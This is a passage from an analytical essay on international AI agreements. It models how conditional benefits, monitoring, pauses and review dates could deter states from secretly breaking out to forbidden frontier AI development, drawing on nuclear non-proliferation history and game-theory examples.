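Selection could produce some of these results, because states that want a bomb may be more likely to seek civilian assistance. Suppose 10 of 100 states want a bomb, and half of those start a weapons programme with or without civilian assistance. Eight of the 10 seek and receive it, compared with 18 of the other 90. About 15% of the assisted states then start programmes, compared with 1.4% of the rest, although the assistance has no effect. The same problem affects the finding on treaty membership, because states with no interest in a bomb give up less by joining.

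*Rewriting the Rules of the NPT* (Pfundstein 2006), an undergraduate economics thesis, models how the treaty could attract states that secretly want a bomb. Such a state values civilian technology more than a peaceful state does, because it can also use the technology for weapons. Membership also makes it look peaceful. If it gains 40 from joining and would lose 100 if caught, it joins unless inspectors have at least a 40% chance of catching it.

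Pfundstein argues that stricter inspections under the treaty's Additional Protocol did not solve this, because states could refuse the protocol and keep receiving technology. Pfundstein proposes making states choose between accepting the protocol and leaving the treaty. An AI provider could likewise supply the benefits with the most capacity only to recipients that accept the strictest inspections.

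*Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2020) argues that assistance can support restraint when suppliers attach conditions. After India's 1974 nuclear test showed the danger of civilian nuclear assistance, most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. According to Stafford and Trager, Gibbons finds that the prospect of nuclear technology persuaded some states to join. Fuhrmann's data cover years before and after this change, so an average over the whole period may understate how well conditional assistance worked later.

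Civilian nuclear power may also make cheating riskier. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a nuclear power programme gives a state more technical capacity but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. In the terms used here, a nuclear power programme raises G but also raises b and shortens L. The studies of assistance mostly measure whether weapons programmes followed, which does not show how large each effect was.

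The history of the NPT gives some support to Stafford and Trager's model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology, but their draft offered other countries little in return. Many objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within a decade. The final 1968 text included a commitment to share peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager interpret this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, since those several countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were not close enough to refuse the deal.

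The historian Dane Swango disputes that this was a bargain. In Swango's account, the United States had not committed in 1968 to helping states that gave up the bomb, and it shared technology with some states outside the treaty. The promise clearly mattered in the negotiations, but suppliers made assistance properly conditional only some years later.

### Which AI benefits add the most capacity

The following order runs roughly from the least useful benefit for breakout to the most useful:

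| Benefit | How it could help a forbidden project | How the provider could limit the help |
|---|---|---|
| Finished services, such as medical diagnosis | Frees some money and staff | Offer each service for one purpose |
| Monitored access to a general model | Helps with programming and research, and produces training data | Block some requests and watch for unusual use |
| Hosted computing | Can train a model if monitoring fails | Check what users are running |
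| Chips | Can train a model at a site the recipient controls | Build limits into the chips and inspect them |
| Weights of an advanced model | Provide a starting point that the recipient can improve in secret | Keep the strongest models back |
| Training for AI researchers | Teaches people to design, improve and hide a project | Teach the use of AI instead of its development |

The order of the last three depends on what the recipient lacks. Dennis and colleagues point out that extra computing power has limited value to a country without skilled people, and that data and algorithms are of little use without enough computing power. Chips would therefore add more to the breakout gain of a country with many engineers and few chips, while training would add more in a rich country with many chips and few engineers. A provider has to apply the capacity test to each recipient separately, because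 a package that is safe to give one could supply what another's programme is missing.

Trained researchers may also emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 report finding that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. If most graduates leave, the training adds little to the recipient's breakout gain, but it is also worth less to the recipient.

Hosted computing is safer when a cloud company offers ready-made tools for building applications than when it rents out direct use of its hardware, because the tools add less to the recipient's capacity to break out. Direct use suits technically advanced users who want to try new designs. A company that rents out hardware has to monitor the work as it happens, because even 1,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run before a monthly check.

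Access to a general model is harder to classify because AI research consists largely of programming and data analysis, and the model can also do this work for permitted purposes. Dennis and colleagues noted in 2025 that the most advanced systems already raised productivity in software work, and that developers with access to powerful models can generate better artificial data for training new ones. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model to make six smaller models much better at reasoning. A recipient could collect that many answers without having the provider's weights, and the provider might find it hard to notice the requests for them among a whole country's ordinary requests.

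The effect on deterrence depends on how much model access speeds up the recipient's research. In the earlier example of a three-year secret project, G was 62. If access made research 50% faster, the project would take two years, G would rise to 91, and access would have to be worth at least 3.3 a year to pass the capacity test. If access made research three times as fast, G would be 135 and access would have to be worth at least 8.2 a year. As models do more research by themselves, the same access contract can go from passing the test to failing it.

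The provider can respond by blocking requests that concern AI development. Suppose unrestricted access is worth 6 a year and adds 74 to the gain from breakout. It fails the test because it puts only 54 at risk, less than the 74 it adds. If blocking lowers the yearly value to 5 and the added gain to 30, access puts 45 at risk and passes. Blocking works only if the provider can tell AI development from other technical work, and a strict filter would also block many legitimate users.

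Some recipients may resist such limits because they want capacity for its own sake. Dennis and colleagues warn that banning recipients from building competing models, or requiring them to use the provider's cloud, could undermine a country's technological self-determination. A government that wants its own capacity would value a finished medical service less than the means to build one, so the provider might have to supply more of the safer benefits to reach the same b.

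Joint work on safety is another possible benefit, but some of it can improve AI capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares research areas by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It identifies shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements as promising areas. Research on verification could shorten the detection lag, so it might strengthen deterrence even if the recipient placed little value on the research.

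## Breakout gains that grow with AI capability

Most of the calculations so far hold the breakout gain G fixed while the agreement lasts, but in AI, G is likely to grow. A forbidden model becomes more valuable as economies and armed forces rely more on AI, and cheaper to build as chips become more plentiful and algorithms improve.

Falling costs can raise G only up to the value of the forbidden capability, but growth in that value has no such limit. Suppose the capability is worth 200 and costs 100 to build, so G is 100. If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, G rises to 167 after one year and 189 after two, but it never exceeds 200.

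### When a fixed benefit stops deterring

Let G grow by a factor γ each year, so that 5% growth means a γ of 1.05. Suppose the recipient gets a benefit of 20 a year, its discount factor δ is 0.9 and the detection lag L is one year. Breaking out then loses it 0.9 × 20/0.1 = 180 in future benefits. That easily deters a breakout worth 100 today, but G eventually passes 180:

| Yearly growth in G | Years until G passes 180 | Years if the benefit is 40 instead of 20 |
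|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.0 | 26.3 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Doubling the benefit gains the provider 14 years at 5% growth but less than two years at 50%.

These dates come from comparing immediate breakout with permanent compliance. When G grows, a plan to break out later can beat both, which was impossible when G was constant. At 5% growth, permanent compliance is worth 200 to the recipient, and immediate breakout is worth 120, including the benefit the recipient keeps during the lag. Complying for 25 years and then breaking out is worth 211. The recipient may therefore comply for decades while intending all along to break out.

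With faster growth, a recipient can be better off waiting even without a benefit. At 50% growth, a breakout worth 100 now will be worth 150 next year, or 135 in today's terms. The provider may then be giving benefits for a delay that would have happened anyway. This assumes that the opportunity will last. A recipient that expects a rival to break out first, or inspectors to improve, might break out as soon as G passes 180.

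A few years of compliance therefore don't prove that the benefit is large enough. The provider needs to estimate how G will grow and commit to increasing the benefit before it falls short. The provider should also look for preparations for breakout, such as stockpiled chips or power connections that permitted work does not need.

Delay may also be worth less to the provider than it seems. If a breakout now would harm the provider by 200 and the harm stays constant, a year's delay lowers the present value of the harm by 20. If the harm grows by 5% a year, the delay lowers it by only 11, and at 50% growth the delay raises it to 270. In that last case, providing benefits in return for delay makes sense only if the provider uses the time to reduce the harm, for example through safety research or better defences.

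### Benefits that grow at the same rate

The provider could instead raise the benefit at the same rate as G. A complying recipient gets b this year, γb next year and γ²b the year after. If δγ is below 1, this stream is worth b/(1 − δγ) today. A violator keeps the first L payments and loses the rest, so the benefit deters breakout if

b/G ≥ (1 − δγ)/(δγ)ᴸ.

Because b and G grow together, a ratio that is high enough in the first year stays high enough. With G starting at 100, the smallest streams that deter are:

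| Yearly growth in G | Benefit in the first year | Benefit 20 years later | Share of the stream's value that comes after the first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 11.1 | 35% |
| 5% | 5.8 | 15.4 | 57% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 6.8 | 90% |

At 5% growth the required ratio is 0.058, about half the 0.111 needed without growth. But the provider saves little overall, because the present value of the whole stream falls only from 111 to 106. The main change is that the provider delivers more of the benefits later, so deterrence depends more on whether the recipient trusts it to keep providing them. If the recipient sees a 5% chance each year that the benefits will stop permanently, it expects to lose 66 instead of 100 by breaking out under the constant stream, and only 51 under the growing one. To restore deterrence, the growing stream would have to start at 11.4.

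The formula has no solution when δγ is 1 or more, but such growth can't last forever. Suppose G grows by 50% a year for five years and then levels off at 759. In principle, the provider could deter breakout by paying nothing for five years and 84 a year from then on, but the recipient would have to give up an increasingly valuable opportunity for those five years in return for a promise of later payments.

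AI-driven growth might make the larger payments affordable. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that economic growth still roughly doubles every year in the group's slowdown scenario, Plan A. A provider whose income doubled every year could raise benefits by 50% a year and still spend a shrinking share of its income on them.

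That growth is an assumption of the scenario. It would also make the recipient richer, so the same payment might matter less to the recipient. The type of benefit also affects whether its value can keep up with G. If a treaty freezes frontier AI, access to the best permitted model stops improving while G keeps growing. Extra computing power could keep pace, but it also makes breakout easier. A fixed share of the provider's AI revenue would avoid both problems and rise without a new vote each year.

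### Why shifting power can defeat a bargain

A provider that can make the later payments may still refuse to. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how this can lead to war even when both sides know all the facts and a deal would leave both better off. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong needs to promise its rival later payments to avoid a war. Once it is strong, it can gain by breaking that promise. The rival expects this and fights while it still has the advantage.

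Suppose a provider and recipient can share gains from AI worth 10 a year, or 100 in present value. Either can instead start a race that destroys a fifth of the value and gives the winner the rest. The recipient has a 60% chance of winning a race today, so racing is worth 48 to the recipient and 32 to the provider. A year of restraint would improve the provider's chances:

| Provider's chance of winning next year | What a race would then be worth to the provider | Most it can credibly promise the recipient today | Does the recipient race now? |
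|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 10 + 0.9 × (100 − 48) = 56.8 | No, if offered at least 48 |
| 90% | 72 | 10 + 0.9 × (100 − 72) = 35.2 | Yes |

In the second case, the provider could promise the recipient more than 35.2, but next year it would do better to race than to keep that promise. The bargain fails if the provider's chance rises above about 72%.

In general, let B be the total to be shared and M₁ and M₂ what the rising and declining states could each secure by fighting. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down if

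δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − M₁(now) − M₂(now).

The left side measures the shift in power over one year, and the right side is what the states save by not fighting. In the example, a rise to 90% makes the left side 32.8 and the right side 20. If the provider's chance instead rose by five percentage points a year, the shift would never exceed the saving, and this obstacle to a deal would disappear.

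A benefit that grows over time is vulnerable to this problem when only the recipient is restrained. The provider keeps advancing, so it is strongest when its payments are largest. If both sides are restrained but the recipient's ability to break out grows, the recipient will be able to demand more later, which gives the provider a reason to race or attack now.

A second reason for war, according to Powell, is that deterring a rival forever may cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Growing benefits could similarly tempt the provider to attack. In the example with 5% growth, the cost of all remaining payments starts at 106 and passes 200 after 13 years. If an attack costing the provider 200 could end the threat for good,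 the provider would prefer to attack at that point.

### How a pause uses up the time to respond

The visible gap between two countries can stay the same while the time to respond to a breakout shrinks. In Gan's model of an AI pause, both countries stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A country that secretly restarts development later in the pause therefore has more computing power.

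The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader's knowledge, but this contribution disappears as the gap closes. The follower must then rely on its own research, which speeds up as computing power grows.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Each country's payoff from cooperating, after paying for enough monitoring (a race gives 1.0) |
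|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

With the payoffs and monitoring costs described earlier, cooperation stops being worthwhile when catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. Inspections could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, from 2035 to 2040.

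The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |

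With cheaper monitoring, a breakout started from month 31.8 onward could not succeed before the scheduled end of the 36-month pause. Matched safety research helps because it makes a pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. Gan estimates that it cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third, but the calculation assumes that the research doesn't change the risk of a breakout. A violator would keep what it had learned about safety, so the research could also make breakout more attractive.

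A conditional benefit can also change when cooperation ends. In the earlier example, the leader gave the follower a benefit of 0.1, which lowered the leader's own payoff by the same amount. If the follower forfeits the benefit as soon as it cheats, cooperation lasts until about month 22. If the follower keeps the benefit unless the leader catches it cheating in time, cooperation ends at about month 18, slightly sooner than with no benefit.

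### Rivals that are close to equal

In the main example, the leader has a comfortable advantage. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original cost no agreement is possible even at the start. Halving that cost would make an agreement possible, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months.

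If the two countries are equally capable, either one moves ahead as soon as it cheats, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. If a six-month lead is enough to win, cooperation cannot be sustained at any point. If winning takes a 12-month lead, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if winning takes an 18-month lead, it can last until month 22.8.

The expected result of a race matters too. Gan's main example gives each country half the strategic control after an open race. If the leader would get 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last date falls to month 10.8. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9. A benefit to the follower might offset this, but it would also make cheating more tempting for the leader. For example, suppose a breakout by the leader is decisive after 12 months of progress at full speed, and the leader's growing computing power speeds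 up the breakout. Without a benefit, the leader's temptation to cheat ends cooperation at month 12.4. A benefit that takes 0.1 from the leader's payoff would end it at about month 7.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations and took several other inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The game also covers only one review at a time, so it leaves out the threat of losing cooperation at later reviews. That threat could make agreements last longer than the model implies, while false alarms could shorten them.

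Two of Gan's assumptions matter especially. The first is that being overtaken is a strategic defeat, although in the main example a leader that restarted on schedule would still reach the most advanced AI first. The second is a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, whereas Gan's simulation of the same scenario gives 80%. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather wait than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to race is not credible. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The finding that growing computing power shortens the time to respond is therefore more reliable than any of the dates.

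Gan's calculation may understate the growth in G because it counts only computing power. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms but must publish them, and a governing body then decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a violator could use all the banned algorithms almost immediately, and warns that a secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. It adds that more companies and countries would become able to attempt such a project as the pause went on.

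### What could keep the gain from growing

Fear of losing control of the AI could slow or reverse the growth in G. Suppose a breakout is worth 200 to the recipient if it goes well, but carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe worth −400. Its expected gain is 170 − 60 = 110. If the recipient comes to believe that the risk is 25%, the expected gain falls to 50.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state's willingness to pause depends partly on what its rival is doing. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a race where the loser gets nothing. If one pauses, the other also prefers to pause when it thinks the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times the benefit of winning, with both measured against losing safely. For a state to pause while its rival races, that ratio must be almost nine. For a laggard with only a 10% chance of winning to pause alongside the leader, it must be at least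 3.7.

As the value of winning rises, a state must also fear a higher risk of catastrophe to keep complying. Under Aarne and Petrie's stability condition, a state that is certain to win any race it survives will still comply if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1/W, where W is the value of winning compared with mutual compliance. (They give the threshold as 1/W, which follows from their condition only when W is 2.) The threshold is 33% when W is 1.5 and 67% when W is 3.

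Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is dangerous even for the winner. In its illustrative payoffs, a country gets 5 if neither races and only 3 if it races alone, so it would need no inducement to hold back. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. But governments may accept the risk anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. A provider of benefits therefore can't rely on fear alone to deter breakout, especially since successful safety research would reduce that fear.

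Limiting the growth of computing power addresses the problem in Gan's model more directly. If computing power stopped growing during a pause, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking. It would also start above 12 months, because the 12-month figure assumes that computing power keeps growing while the follower catches up. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would also help, by raising its initial catch-up time to 13.3 months. If the rivals are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive, Gan's formula implies that cooperation would last until month 12.4 if computing power doubles every six months, and until about month 22 if it doubles every year.

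Such a limit would also restrict permitted uses of AI, and it might have to cover ordinary electronics. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A's response if consumer chip production were on track to roughly double. Governments could cap production and let companies trade allowances, or require designs that can't train AI. Neither measure would remove the danger posed by banned algorithms.

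*AI breakout time* proposes setting limits based on how long a violator would need to reach a dangerous capability, so that others have time to catch it. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is its precedent. Such limits would automatically account for growth in both chips and algorithms, if inspectors could estimate the breakout time. Governments would have to tighten the limits as that time shrank, and the recipient of the benefits might then ask for more in return.

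### Review dates and conditions for ending restraint

A shorter agreement gives G less time to grow. At 20% annual growth, a G of 100 becomes 249 after five years and 619 after ten. A shorter agreement is not necessarily less safe. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a five-year slowdown that developers use well could reduce the risk of AI takeover far more than a ten-year one they use badly.

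Regular reviews can achieve part of this without a fixed end date that could unravel the agreement. Suppose the provider resets the benefit every two years, setting it high enough to deter breakout at the end of each period. With 20% growth and a one-year detection lag, it needs to pay 16 a year for the first two years and 23 a year for the next two. The recipient might try to get more by building up its capacity just before a review. The provider could prevent this by tying increases to something the recipient can't easily change, such as the world's total stock of AI chips.

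The two sides also need to know when restraint should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None included conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly relied on time limits and rights of withdrawal.

Finke compares possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training:

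- A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but says nothing about whether AI has become safe. Developers that expect the limit to lapse can also prepare for it, so the race may effectively begin before the agreement ends.
- Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is a more accurate guide, but experts do not agree on how much is enough.
- A record without AI accidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. Safety under the limits also doesn't show that AI would be safe without them.

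Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire.

A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke's example is a state outside the agreement that starts building a data centre large enough to match the members. The notice period is four months because the fastest such construction so far took about that long. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice. A longer period gives the other members more time to respond to a withdrawal, but leaves members less protected from an outsider that is catching up.

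The prospect of lawful development can deter breakout if violators lose the right to take part. Suppose the gain from breakout, G, is 100 now and grows by 20% a year. In five years the members will lift the limit, and lawful development will then be worth 80% as much to the recipient as breakout. That prospect is worth 118 today, so the recipient would wait even without other benefits. But a year before the limit ends, breaking out would be worth 207 and waiting only 179. A payment of about 31 when the limit ends would make up the difference.

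This depends on the recipient believing that the members will lift the limit. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they ever will, the prospect is worth 59 today instead of 118, and the provider again has to offer other benefits. Vague conditions, or conditions that one member can block indefinitely, therefore mean that the provider must offer more from the start to deter breakout.
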